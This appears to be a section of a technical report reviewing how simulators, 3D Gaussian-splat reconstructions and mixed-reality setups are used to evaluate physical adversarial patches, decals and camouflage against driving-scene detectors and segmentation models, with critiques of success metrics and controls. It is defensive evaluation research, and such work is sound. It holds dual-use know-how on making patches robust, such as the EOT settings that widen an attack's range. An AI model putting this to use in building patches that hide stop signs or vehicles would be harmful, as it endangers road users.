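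The CARLA-GeAR team optimises each patch on 100 images of the scene in which it will appear, which makes the attack easier. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much such tailoring can help. On 24 near-vertical views, their printable decal for all vehicles fooled a segmentation model in 41.7% of cases, while decals optimised separately for each view succeeded every time. That second result is an upper limit, because nobody can change a printed decal for each frame. CARLA-GeAR's patches are tailored less closely than the per-view decals but more closely than the decal for all vehicles, since each patch has to work from many positions but only in one place.

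*CARLA-based Adversarial Attack Assessment on Autonomous Vehicles* (Lan, Choong and colleagues, 2024), presented at the VehicleSec symposium, describes CARLA-A3, the tool closest to this report's running example. Its five modules set up the scene, generate a pattern, put it on a sign, run a detector and calculate the scores. The team repeated the same scenario with stop-sign patches from four attack methods in one demonstration, and in different weather with both clean and adversarial signs in another. The tool is useful for setting up a sign test, but the team published videos without success rates, so the demonstrations provide no evidence about how well such attacks work.

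*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the four platforms. Its latest version covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors in 8,256 evaluations. For each attack in the main test, the program renders 7,200 images, one for each combination of three objects, ten weather settings, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three places. The images cover only three places, however, and the detectors' results on neighbouring views are not independent.

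### Random noise as a control

Lian and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) differently from the earlier sections:

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

$M$ is an accuracy score, usually recall, which is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 ordinary cars. When the cars have an adversarial texture, it misses 30 of those 80 but finds 10 of the 20 it had missed before, so it now finds 60. This formula gives an ASR of 25%. The definition used elsewhere in this report counts only the 80 cars found at first and gives 30/80, or 37.5%. The formula gives a negative rate when an attack makes objects easier to detect, as some attacks on people did.

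The random-noise images are the most useful part of the benchmark because they show how much any strange texture lowers a detector's performance. The table compares detectors' average precision on random noise and on ACTIVE, one of the strongest vehicle attacks in the benchmark.

| Detector | Ordinary car | Random noise | ACTIVE | Relative drop, noise | Relative drop, ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
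| Faster R-CNN | 77.2% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 51% | 82% |
| DINO | 78.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% | 55% | 70% |
| RetinaNet | 85.0% | 51.1% | 34.9% | 40% | 59% |
| YOLOv8 | 92.9% | 79.1% | 76.1% | 15% | 18% |

Random noise accounts for more than half of the drop on all four detectors, and for most of it on YOLOv8. Six of the eight vehicle attacks lowered YOLOv8's score less than random noise did. The comparison slightly disadvantages the attacks, because some of them come from work on aerial images and depth estimation. Even so, an ASR of 15% on this benchmark may mean that the optimised pattern contributed nothing.

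Attacks on vehicles lowered detectors' average recall by up to 50%, while attacks on people lowered it by less than 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle attacks work better because their designers optimised them in 3D. Coverage may matter as much, since a texture over a whole car is visible from every side, but a flat patch on someone's chest faces the camera from at most three of the eight directions tested.

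Success rates were also lower than in the original papers. Lian and colleagues attribute this to newer detectors and harder conditions. When they removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and distant views, the attacks on YOLOv7 became notably stronger. They removed all of these at once, so the result does not show which condition had weakened the attacks.

### Differences between scenes

Zhang and colleagues used their DCI dataset to compare three camouflage textures on one model of car. DCI contains seven typical traffic scenes, each in three kinds of weather, and a larger set of images from more than 20,000 positions. The table gives the fall in average precision, in percentage points, on the larger set.

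| Detector | Original paint | FCA | ASA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 65.4% | 8.6 | 23.8 | 8.0 |
| YOLOv6 | 73.4% | 5.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 56.8% | 9.6 | 12.1 | 6.3 |

Zhang and colleagues call ASA the most effective attack, with an average drop twice that of the others. Most of that lead comes from YOLOv3. On YOLOv6, the newest of the three detectors, ASA and DAS did equally well.

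The ranking also changes from scene to scene. In one scene with a left turn at noon, all three attacks made the car easier for both YOLO models to detect, but harder for Faster R-CNN. YOLOv3's average precision was 42.2% with the original paint and between 55.8% and 69.6% with the adversarial textures. A tester who had rendered only that scene and run only the YOLO models would have concluded that the attacks backfire. The dataset has no random texture, so it can't show whether any bright pattern would also have made the car easier to detect.

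The researchers also conclude that results within a scene were similar in different weather, but their data do not support this for every scene. At the traffic circle, YOLOv3 scored 77.0% on the unaltered car at noon and 39.0% at night. A second paper on the dataset, *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), again covers three detectors and three attacks, so it is not an independent check.

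CARLA-GeAR's patches were not particularly sensitive to weather either. The team compared five settings, from clear noon to light rain, so the result applies only to mild weather. They left out night, fog and heavy rain because the models' training data did not include them.

A poor choice of score can also hide an attack's effect. In CARLA-GeAR's detection tests, mean average precision barely changed, although the researchers could see the patches' effect in the images. The score covers every labelled object in the scene, including small and partly hidden ones, so errors near the billboard have little influence on it. Counting the nearby objects that the detector stops detecting would be more sensitive.

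### How current the results are

Most of these findings date from before 2025. The DCI tests used detectors from 2022 or earlier, and CARLA-GeAR's two single-image detectors date from 2015 and 2017. PADetBench's latest version is newer, but its most recent YOLO model is YOLOv8, from 2023. The platforms stay useful for longer because testers can run new models on the same scenes. For example, *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) reused one of CARLA-GeAR's billboard scenes to test a new defence.

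Newer studies, including *Dynamic Deception* and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), still rely on CARLA. The latter study put patches on simulated trucks, which have large flat surfaces, and rendered them from several viewpoints. Its digital tests also used grey, white and random-noise patches as controls. The decal study, from September 2026, is the most useful recent example because it reports how success changes with the camera's position.

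### A sweep over altitude and angle

Shrestha and colleagues rendered 12,562 aerial images of ten vehicles in a simulated city. They placed the camera directly instead of flying a simulated drone, so they knew its exact position in every image.

They first checked the camera. They put nine square markers, each 3.11 m wide, into the scene and viewed them from 16 positions at altitudes of 8 to 120 m. For each of 115 marker observations, they compared the marker's position in the image with the position predicted by the geometry. The simulator measured object and camera positions from separate origins almost 40 m apart. Correcting for this reduced the average error by a factor of roughly 1,000, to 0.87 pixels. The focal length that best fitted the markers was 710.5 pixels, close to the calculated 710.8.

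This check takes little effort and is worth copying. An uncorrected offset of 40 m would have put the decals in the wrong part of the image, and the program would not have reported an error.

The researchers then sampled nine altitudes from 20 to 60 m, twelve angles from 0 degrees (straight down) to 70 degrees, and eight compass directions, for a total of 864 combinations. They spaced the angles more closely above 30 degrees, where the shape of the roof in the image changes fastest. They also shifted each position at random by up to 2 m and 2 degrees.

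The researchers kept three vehicles for testing and digitally inserted the decal into images of them. The table shows the results for the printable-colour decal against SegFormer-B0, one of the two models they used to make it. The altitude rows include only near-vertical views. The third column gives the number of views in which the model found the vehicle when it had no decal.

| Condition | Range | Views | ASR |
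|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from vertical | 0–10° | 357 | 28.9% |
| | 10–20° | 217 | 22.6% |
| | 20–30° | 192 | 17.2% |
| | 30–40° | 394 | 7.4% |
| | 40–50° | 328 | 4.0% |
| | 50–60° | 228 | 0.9% |
| | 60–70° | 80 | 0% |
| Altitude | 19–30 m | 68 | 69.1% |
| | 30–40 m | 55 | 18.2% |
| | 40–50 m | 60 | 6.7% |
| | 50–63 m | 55 | 3.6% |
| Time of day | Morning | 367 | 17.4% |
| | Midday | 1,036 | 11.8% |
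| | Evening | 397 | 10.8% |

Altitude affected the decal's success far more than any other factor. The decal succeeded in 12.7% of cases averaged over all views, but the rates at the lowest and highest altitudes were very different from that average. The 2 m decal is about 71 pixels wide from 20 m up and 24 pixels wide from 60 m, so much less of the pattern reaches the model at 60 m.

The effect of angle is harder to interpret, because the camera also moves further away as the angle grows. At altitude $h$ and angle $\theta$, the distance to the vehicle is $h/\cos\theta$. Distance shrinks both sides of the decal in the image, and the tilt shrinks one of them again, so the number of pixels it covers is proportional to

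$$\frac{\cos^3\theta}{h^2}$$

At 60 degrees, the decal covers an eighth as many pixels as it does from directly above at the same altitude. Tripling the altitude has a similar effect, reducing the number to a ninth. Success may therefore fall with angle mostly because the decal covers fewer pixels, rather than because the view is slanted. Repeating the sweep at a constant distance from the vehicle would separate the two effects, which is easy in a simulator but very difficult with a real drone.

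Shrestha and colleagues optimised the decal only on views within 8 degrees of vertical, so the sweep shows the conditions under which this particular decal works. A decal optimised on slanted views might do better at 40 degrees and worse at zero.

The control, an ordinary cargo marking, had almost no effect on SegFormer-B0 at any angle or altitude, which suggests that the optimised pattern causes the trend. In the same sweep on the detector RetinaNet, the decal did little better than the marking. Around 15 degrees, the decal succeeded in 3.2% of cases and the marking in 2.6%. Around 65 degrees, the rates were 5.5% and 5.4%. The pattern adds too little on RetinaNet to have a measurable envelope.

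None of the 80 views beyond 60 degrees produced a successful attack, but they show at most three vehicles, so they are not 80 independent trials. If they were, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 3.7%. With three failures in three independent trials, it is 63%, and rendering the same vehicles from more angles would not lower it.

Results also differed among the three vehicles. SegFormer-B0 often missed much of the box truck's plain body, and putting any object on the roof tended to improve its prediction. A grey square improved the match between the predicted and true outlines in 96% of the truck's views, and the cargo marking did so in 98%. The average therefore combines results for two pickups, which the decal could hide, and a truck, which the decal often made easier to segment. The same decal would have a lower ASR on a fleet with a larger share of trucks.

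The simulated city came with only ten suitable vehicle models. Shrestha and colleagues point out that adding more would require obtaining the models and rendering again, but not changing the method. The equivalent for a traffic-sign test is to add more signs, poles, backgrounds and junctions before adding more camera positions.

### What renderers get wrong

Simulated images can look very realistic. Lian and colleagues invite readers to pick out the simulated pictures from a set in which every picture is simulated. Looking realistic to people is weak evidence that a neural network would respond to the images as it does to photographs.

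Nesti and colleagues had direct evidence that CARLA's images differ from real ones, because they had to adjust three of their networks to the simulated images before testing them. They did this by updating the stored averages that the networks use to scale their internal signals. The adjustment improved the networks' performance but made them slightly different from the ones a car would use. Shrestha and colleagues similarly trained most of their victim models further on simulated images.

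Materials are a likely source of error when simulating traffic signs. An ordinary matt surface does not return headlamp light as real retroreflective sheeting does, so a night test needs a simulated material that does. Ink, varnish and vinyl also have their own gloss, which the tester has to measure or guess. In the decal study, the lighting on the decal is also approximate, because the researchers added it after rendering the scene.

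Simulators often omit or simplify sensor noise and camera processing. The decal images contain no motion blur because the camera does not move while the program renders a frame. A tester can add blur, noise, compression and sharpening afterwards, but these effects match a particular camera only if someone has measured that camera.

Simulated scenes also lack variety. All of CARLA-GeAR's scenes come from one simulated town, which the team chose for its realistic surfaces. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's towns are too limited for a comprehensive test of driving. A patch may work better or worse in a real city, among faded signs, overhanging branches and shop fronts that resemble signs.

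Testers can deal with unmeasured rendering settings by varying them at random, a technique known as domain randomisation. For each image, the program draws new values for gloss, colour, sunlight, exposure, noise and blur from plausible ranges. When this is done while making a patch, it is expectation over transformation (EOT) with a renderer supplying the transformations. In a test, it shows how much the result depends on the unmeasured settings. If the attack success rate stays between 55% and 65% across all the draws, the exact settings hardly matter. If it ranges from 5% to 90%, the tester needs to measure the real material or camera before drawing a conclusion.

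Randomisation only covers effects the renderer can produce. If the renderer has no model of retroreflection, for example, varying the gloss values will not imitate it. Shrestha and colleagues randomised the decal's surface, ink and lighting during optimisation, but not the rendering of the rest of the scene. They note that it is untested whether randomising the rest of the scene would bring simulated and physical results closer together.

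### From simulator to printed billboard

In an early comparison, Cornelius and colleagues recreated a physical attack in the CARLA simulator. Their printed T-shirt had made a detector label its wearer a bird with 98% confidence. They copied the pattern onto a simulated pedestrian and got the same label with the same confidence, but only from a limited set of camera positions. The matching scores come from single images, so they are weak evidence that the simulator would predict a real-world success rate.

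In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues attacked segmentation models with roadside billboards, first in digital images and then in CARLA, where they tuned patches to a particular scene. Finally, they printed a billboard and tested it outdoors. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) gives its size as 1 × 2 m.

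According to that survey, the poster could hide the target object, but Nesti and colleagues concluded that the attacks were notably less effective in the real world and questioned their practical relevance. In a follow-up, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022), Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues found that both digital and real patches had a visible effect, but often only in the area around the patch. These findings are compatible if the poster could hide something beside it but had little effect on the rest of the street.

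The simulation seems to have predicted the ranking of the attacks better than their strength. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), another survey, reports that patches made with EOT were more robust than ordinary ones both in CARLA and outdoors. A tester could therefore have used the simulator to choose which kind of patch to print, but not to estimate how well it would work outdoors.

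The comparison cannot show why the effect shrank. CARLA's towns are fictional, so moving outdoors changed the street, the light, the camera and the billboard's surface at once. Size can also have a large effect. The billboard patches in CARLA-GeAR, which the same group built later, are 3.7 times as wide and high as the printed poster, so the poster seen from 5 m looks only as large as one of those patches seen from 18.5 m.

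Results also depend on the victim model. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that patches made for one segmentation model had little effect on others. The effects stayed near the patch in convolutional networks, which process images through small filters, but not in transformers. A billboard result from 2022 is therefore a poor guide to how a current transformer would respond, even on the same street.

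A fairer test of the simulator would start with the printed poster. The tester would photograph it from known positions, recreate the street in the simulator, and render the poster at the same size from the same positions. The tester would then run the victim model on each photograph and its matching render to see whether it makes the same errors on both.

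## Testing in 3D reconstructions of real places

Software can build a 3D reconstruction of a real place, such as the junction where a particular stop sign stands, from photographs taken there. A tester can then put the camera anywhere in the scene, as in a hand-built simulator with invented streets. Most of the studies below use a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting.

### How Gaussian splatting works

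Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023) introduced the technique in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*. It represents a scene as a cloud of coloured, translucent blobs. Each blob is a 3D Gaussian, densest at its centre and fading outwards. It can be round, flat or long and thin, so a few stretched blobs can represent a signpost. The software builds the cloud in five steps:

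1. Take many overlapping photographs of a scene in which nothing moves.
2. Match details that appear in several photographs, and calculate from them where each camera stood. This also produces a sparse set of 3D points.
3. Put a blob at each point.
4. Render the blobs from the position of one photograph, compare the result with the photograph, and adjust the blobs' position, size, shape, opacity and colour to reduce the difference.
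5. Repeat thousands of times, adding blobs where detail is missing and occasionally removing some.

The real scenes in the 2023 paper each had one to five million blobs after training. Training took about 35 to 45 minutes on one graphics card, and the finished scenes rendered at 30 or more frames per second.

To colour a pixel, the renderer goes through the blobs behind it from front to back:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

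Here $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th blob and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. If the first blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the second 0.5, the first supplies 60% of the colour and the second 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The remaining 20% comes from whatever is behind them.

Kerbl and colleagues found artefacts in areas of their reconstructions that the photographs covered poorly, and in views that overlapped little with the photographs, so a tester has to photograph the sign from the whole range of positions to be tested. Kerbl and colleagues also kept every eighth photograph out of training and compared it with a render from the same position. A tester can copy this check and run the victim model on both pictures. Photographs alone do not determine the scale of a scene, so giving distances in metres requires one measured length, such as the width of the sign.

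A blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction, which helps to reproduce shiny surfaces. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an attack that uses this to hide several textures in one scene, each visible only from certain directions. A matt print cannot change colour with the viewing direction, so the tester should check that a patch added to a reconstruction keeps the same colours when viewed from different sides.

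### Putting a patch into the scene

AdvScene, which Yuan and Zhang published in May 2026, tests a patch by adding it to a 3D reconstruction of a scene. The tester first reconstructs the clean scene, then chooses one view, called the anchor, and uses an existing attack program to make a patch for the object in that view. Next, the tester embeds the patch in the 3D scene, renders the scene from other positions, and runs the victim model on the renders. Once made, the patch stays fixed, as a printed one would.

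Embedding the patch is the hard part because the attack program supplies only one picture of the patched object. Many arrangements of blobs match that picture, including a layer that floats in front of the sign and no longer lines up with it as soon as the camera moves.

AdvScene uses two sets of blobs to deal with this. It keeps the blobs that already form the object's surface and changes only their colour and opacity. These are often too coarse to reproduce the patch's fine pattern, so it also adds a dense set of new blobs, whose position and size can change too. It fits a plane to the object's front surface and places the new blobs on that plane.

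It then adjusts both sets to minimise a weighted sum of five losses. The first two compare pictures from the anchor view:

$$L_{patch} = \frac{\sum_p M(p)\,|I(p)-I^{\star}(p)|}{\sum_p M(p)} \qquad L_{keep} = \frac{\sum_p (1-M(p))\,|I(p)-I^{0}(p)|}{\sum_p (1-M(p))}$$

$M$ is 1 for pixels inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, $I$ is the current render, $I^{\star}$ is the attacked picture, and $I^{0}$ is a render of the clean scene. $L_{patch}$ is the average error inside the patch, and $L_{keep}$ is the average unwanted change outside it.

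Two more losses apply from other camera positions, where no attacked picture exists. One penalises any change to the scene outside the area that the patch's blobs cover in that view. The other penalises opacity outside the same area, to prevent floating haze. The fifth loss keeps the new blobs on the surface:

$$L_{normal} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{g \in N}\left(\frac{\min(|d_g|,\,\tau)}{\tau}\right)^2$$

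$N$ is the set of new blobs, $d_g$ is the distance that blob $g$ has moved off its starting surface, and $\tau$ is a cap that stops one stray blob from dominating the sum. The program also enforces a hard limit on how far each blob can move.

Yuan and Zhang switched off each part in turn. Without the new blobs, the error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333, and without changes to the old ones it rose to 0.180, so both sets are necessary. The evidence for the other parts is weaker. Removing the losses for other camera positions changed the results very little, and removing $L_{keep}$, which is meant to limit the error outside the patch, lowered that error from 0.028 to 0.001. Yuan and Zhang measured only errors in colour and depth, so the comparison does not show which parts matter for the attack's success.

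### The operational envelope

The result is a map of the conditions in which the patch works. Yuan and Zhang define the operational envelope as

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

where $\theta$ is one viewing condition, $\Theta$ the set of conditions under test, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each condition consists of nine numbers: three for the direction in which the camera points, three for its position relative to the object, and three for the zoom and the horizontal and vertical shift of the picture.

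An average attack success rate (ASR) loses this information. A hiding patch that works only from 4 to 9 m might have the same ASR as one that works from 10 m outwards, but only the second could make a car at 25 mph miss the stop. Adding distant positions where the patch fails also lowers the ASR without changing the envelope.

### Real photographs against matching renders

Yuan and Zhang checked the renders using seven objects: three traffic signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a binder, a book, an envelope and a laptop. They used an average of about 305 images of each scene. They made a patch for each object, embedded it in the reconstruction, then printed it and attached it to the real object. For every photograph of the printed patch, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the patched scene from there. They attacked a Vision Transformer (ViT) classifier, which they had also used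 to make the patches, and counted an attack as successful if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

They compared AdvScene with a flat overlay, which warps the digital patch to fit each view and pastes it onto a render of the clean scene.

| Distance | Angle | Real ASR | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
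| | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

Within 3 m, AdvScene was off by at most 5.3 points. The overlay was off by more than 10 points in seven of the eight groups.

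Beyond 3 m, AdvScene predicted about 1.7 times the real success rate. The overlay underestimated the rate but was closer in both groups. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction and the estimated camera position matter more at that range because the object covers fewer pixels. But the overlay used the same clean renders, so the difference between the two methods must come from how each one draws the patch.

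### What 99.30% consistency means

Yuan and Zhang summarise the comparison with a measure they call consistency:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - |\text{ASR}_{\text{rendered}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{real}}|$$

For all images together it is 1 − |0.4596 − 0.4526|, or 99.30%, against 93.54% for the overlay. These figures compare averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. AdvScene's estimates were 4 points too low in the closest head-on group and 17 too high in the furthest one, but its overall average was off by only 0.7 points. If each of the eight groups counts equally, AdvScene's average error is 6.3 points and the overlay's is 19.0.

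Researchers who test robots in reconstructed rooms use a more demanding measure. *PolaRiS* (2025) compares the real and simulated success rates of several robot control programs, and reports their correlation and a score for ranking errors. Across the eight groups above, the correlation with the real ASR is about 0.94 for AdvScene and 0.26 for the overlay. The 0.94 is better evidence for AdvScene than the 99.30% because it shows that the renders mostly reproduce where the patch is strong and where it is weak.

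Errors can also cancel within a group. The overall success rates of 45.26% and 45.96% would be possible if the real and rendered results agreed on anywhere from 8.8% to 99.3% of the images. If the two sets of results were independent, they would agree on about half of the images, and the consistency would still be 99.30%.

Comparing the pictures pair by pair would settle this. In each pair, the attack succeeds in both pictures, in neither, only in the photograph or only in the render. Counting these four outcomes would show how often a success in a render is also a success in reality, which a tester needs to know to trust the edge of an envelope. The pairs already exist, so this would take no new photographs. The tester should also report the counts for each object, because seven objects are a small sample however many photographs there are of each.

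In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and Lilja (2024) studied the same problem for ordinary driving, using NeRFs, an older kind of reconstruction. They ran object detectors on real and rendered images and found that two measures of image similarity, FID and LPIPS, were strong indicators of the gap between the results. FID compares whole sets of images, and LPIPS compares two pictures through the internal signals of a neural network. Either can serve as a first check of a reconstruction before anyone prints a patch.

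### Flat overlays at steep angles

The largest error in the table is the overlay's 59.85% in close views from more than 45 degrees, where the printed patch succeeded in 0.19% of photographs. Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlay can still look like a patch seen from the front when the camera moves to the side, unlike a real patch.

This is a good reason to distrust crude overlays, but it is weaker evidence against more careful digital insertion. REAP fits its digital patches with a perspective transform based on the sign's corners, which narrows a patch on a flat sign just as a real change of viewpoint does. AdvScene describes the overlay in its test too briefly to show why the warp failed so badly.

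The printed patches also sometimes worked at steep angles. Between 1 and 3 m, the group above 45 degrees had the highest real success rate of all, at 66.89%. "Over 45 degrees" covers very different views, since a flat patch keeps 71% of its width at 45 degrees but only 26% at 75. The groups may also contain different objects. A success rate of 0.19% requires more than 500 photographs, and if most show one or two objects, the result may depend on those objects as much as on the angle.

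### Tests on 87 scenes

Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from all sides, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo Open Dataset. They made a new patch for each scene, which covered 20% of the object by default. For each of the nine viewing dimensions, they rendered 91 values, each with three small variations, for a total of 2,457 views per scene. They attacked three classifiers and two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR.

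For untargeted and hiding attacks, they subtracted the failure rate on the clean scene from the failure rate with the patch. This removes failures that happen anyway in difficult views, but not failures that any sticker of the same size would cause, so the results for these attacks still need a size-matched control.

Attacks succeeded most often near the anchor view and less often as the camera moved away, with the sharpest drop for targeted attacks. Rolling the camera had little effect because the patch stays the same size in the picture. Zooming out weakened the attack, while zooming in strengthened it until the effect levelled off or the object's surroundings were no longer in the picture. Larger patches worked better but failed at the same distances and angles, and round and square patches worked over similar ranges of viewpoints.

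The attacks weakened faster in the driving scenes. The effect of moving the camera sideways could also depend on the direction, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only and the anchor view is therefore already slanted. The two detectors had different envelopes for the same scenes.

The team also compared ways of making a targeted patch, using the object scenes.

| Setting | Effect on the envelope |
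|---|---|
| No expectation over transformation (EOT) | Almost no success away from the anchor view |
| Weak EOT: rotation up to 5°, scale 0.95–1.05 | Slightly wider |
| Strong EOT: rotation up to 20°, scale 0.7–1.25 | Much wider |
| Very strong EOT: rotation up to 30°, scale 0.6–1.4 | No consistent gain over strong EOT |
| Only the geometric changes in EOT | About as wide as full EOT in angle, narrower in distance |
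| Only blur, or only camera effects | Almost no success |
| Non-printability score (NPS), weight 0 to 0.5 | No systematic change |
| Total variation, weight 0 to 5 | Small gains at some distances |

The result for geometric changes is convincing because the test consists of changes in geometry. The table provides little evidence about NPS, however. The embedded patch keeps the colours of the digital file and is never printed, so a penalty on unprintable colours cannot help. The renders also leave out motion blur and the processing of a particular camera, which puts the blur and camera settings at a similar disadvantage.

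Patches did not transfer between scenes. When a patch made for a book in one scene was moved to a book in another, the model gave the attacker's chosen label hardly more often than it did with no patch. Both the book and its location had changed, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

Two things limit what these larger tests show about driving:

- **Sweeps along single dimensions.** Each sweep changes one number and keeps the other eight close to their anchor values, but a car's approach changes distance and angle together. Covering every combination with only ten values per dimension would take a billion renders. For a traffic sign, rendering the views along a car's actual path is more practical.
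- **Validation on one model.** The matched photographs cover targeted attacks on a single classifier. Nobody compared the renders with photographs for the two detectors or for hiding attacks, which are the only attacks in the driving scenes. The renders were also unreliable beyond 3 m, and a camera in a car that passes 3 m to the side of a sign is never closer than that.

### Changing light and moving objects

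AdvScene covers flat, fixed patches in scenes that are mostly still. An ordinary reconstruction also keeps the lighting in the original photographs. In *R-PGA* (2026), Lou, Liang and colleagues separate an object's own colour from the light on it to render it under new lighting. They use this to design camouflage for cars. A second program, trained on pictures from the CARLA simulator, changes the background to match the new lighting.

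Their physical test shows how much lighting can change the results. They put printed camouflage on a 1:24 model car and took about 1,200 photographs of each design, from distances equivalent to 4.8 to 12 m at full size. One earlier design, GCAC, reduced YOLOv3's average precision to 23% in normal light but only to 82% in low light, compared with 92% for the plain car. A reconstruction made in normal light would have missed this difference. The new design was more stable, at 18% in normal light, 30% in strong light and 36% in low light.

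Other teams optimise attacks inside reconstructions too. *3DGAA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes an object's shape as well as its colours. Such attacks need testing outside the reconstruction, because the optimiser may have exploited flaws in the blobs that real objects don't have.

The basic technique assumes that nothing moves while the photographer works, so traffic is a problem. *Real2Sim* (2026) models moving objects separately from the background, which lets a tester edit each one individually. The demonstration uses two Waymo sequences and does not include an attack.

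### Driving through a reconstruction

A reconstruction can also support a closed-loop test. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a 450 m residential street in Munich from a research car's recording. CARLA calculates how the simulated car moves, and the reconstruction supplies the camera images. The team ran the same steering model on the real street, in the reconstruction and in plain CARLA images of the street, three times each at 20 km/h.

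The car completed the route in all three real runs and all three runs in the reconstruction. With plain CARLA images, it left the road or crashed after 20% to 23% of the route in every run. A tester who had tried a patch only in plain CARLA might have blamed the patch for failures that also happen without it.

Completing the route is a coarse measure, however. In the reconstruction, the car was outside the driving corridor at 67.3% of the recorded positions, by about half a metre on average, while the real car never left it. The images also differed from the real ones, with a typical pixel error of about 15% of the brightness range over 3,144 matched views, compared with 27% for plain CARLA.

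Jannussi and colleagues did not test any attack. Their model controls only the steering, while a separate controller holds the speed constant. A stop-sign test would need a system that detects the sign and brakes, and a patch embedded in the reconstruction. It would also need a clean run and a run with a size-matched control on the same street, since errors in the reconstruction can change the car's path even without a patch.

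## Mixed-reality tests: real hardware with virtual objects

The Munich reconstruction gave the steering model realistic images, but CARLA still calculated how the car moved. A mixed-reality test adds real hardware to the loop, such as a car, a small robot or a camera. This suits traffic signs because the tester can change a virtual sign by loading another file, and a real car can run a virtual stop sign on an empty track without endangering anyone.

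Engineers have tested ordinary driving in mixed reality for years, but hardly anyone has tested adversarial objects this way. As of December 2026, no published mixed-reality test seems to report how often an adversarial sign or patch succeeds. Most of the evidence below comes from ordinary driving or from other kinds of attack. It is useful for judging how accurate the method is, but is little help in judging how dangerous patches are.

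### Four kinds of setup

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Twenty-eight ran a real vehicle on a road or track in a partly or fully virtual environment, 21 used methods that the review classes as mixed reality, and only three put a real camera in the loop. Its list of research topics has no category for adversarial objects.

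The review also classifies six components of each test separately as real, simulated or a mixture. These are the road and weather, other road users, perception, localisation (working out where the vehicle is), the steering and brakes, and the computer that runs the driving software.

For a patch test, four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

| Setup | Patch, place and light | Lens and camera processing | Vision model | Vehicle action |
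|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual sign in a real car's camera images | Patch computed, surroundings real | Real for the surroundings, imitated for the patch | Real | Real |
| Real vehicle that receives simulated images | Computed | Computed | Real | Real, often with a small robot or drone |
| Real camera that films a simulated scene on a screen | Computed, then shown on the screen | Real, with added screen effects | Real | Computed |
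| Simulator that sends commands to a real vehicle | Computed | Computed | Real | Real, but it may not affect the next image |

The patch is virtual in all four, so none tests a printed patch. Limiting the virtual patch to colours measured from the printer's output helps, as it does for patches shown on a screen.

### A virtual sign in real camera images

Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-on-Wheels*, draw virtual people and objects into the camera images of a moving car. Their system repeats six steps:

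1. The car's stereo camera records a colour image and estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows.
2. A high-precision positioning unit supplies the camera's position and direction.
3. The program renders the virtual object from that position, with sunlight that matches the weather, place and time of day.
4. It adds the object's shadow and uses the measured distances to hide any part that a real object would block.
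5. It blends the result into the camera image and passes the image to the driving software.
6. The software brakes or steers the real car, which changes the next image.

The team tried 40 variations of dangerous situations on a two-seat electric vehicle. One of its two driving systems detects objects, tracks them and plans the car's speed in separate stages. This system hit virtual jaywalkers in 12.5% of runs when nothing blocked the view, and in 96% when they stepped out from behind an obstruction. A human driver who watched the same altered video collided in 8% of the blocked-view runs, so most of the system's collisions in that scenario were avoidable.

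Shen and colleagues blame both the short reaction time and the texture of the virtual walls, which made the software miss detections even though nobody had optimised it to fool a model. A virtual patch therefore needs a size-matched control as much as a printed one does.

None of the objects in these tests was adversarial. With an adversarial sign, the same loop would test detection, tracking, planning and braking together on a real car. But it would miss much of what a camera does to the image of a real sign, because the program adds the virtual sign after the camera has processed the frame. The virtual sign would stay sharp and free of noise even when the rest of the frame is blurred, unless the tester adds matching effects.

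If the car has sensors besides a colour camera, the virtual sign has to appear in their data too. The system in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* blends virtual objects into both the colour images and the depth images, 50 times a second. If a sign appeared only in the colour images, driving software that combines the two might reject it because the depth images would show empty space there.

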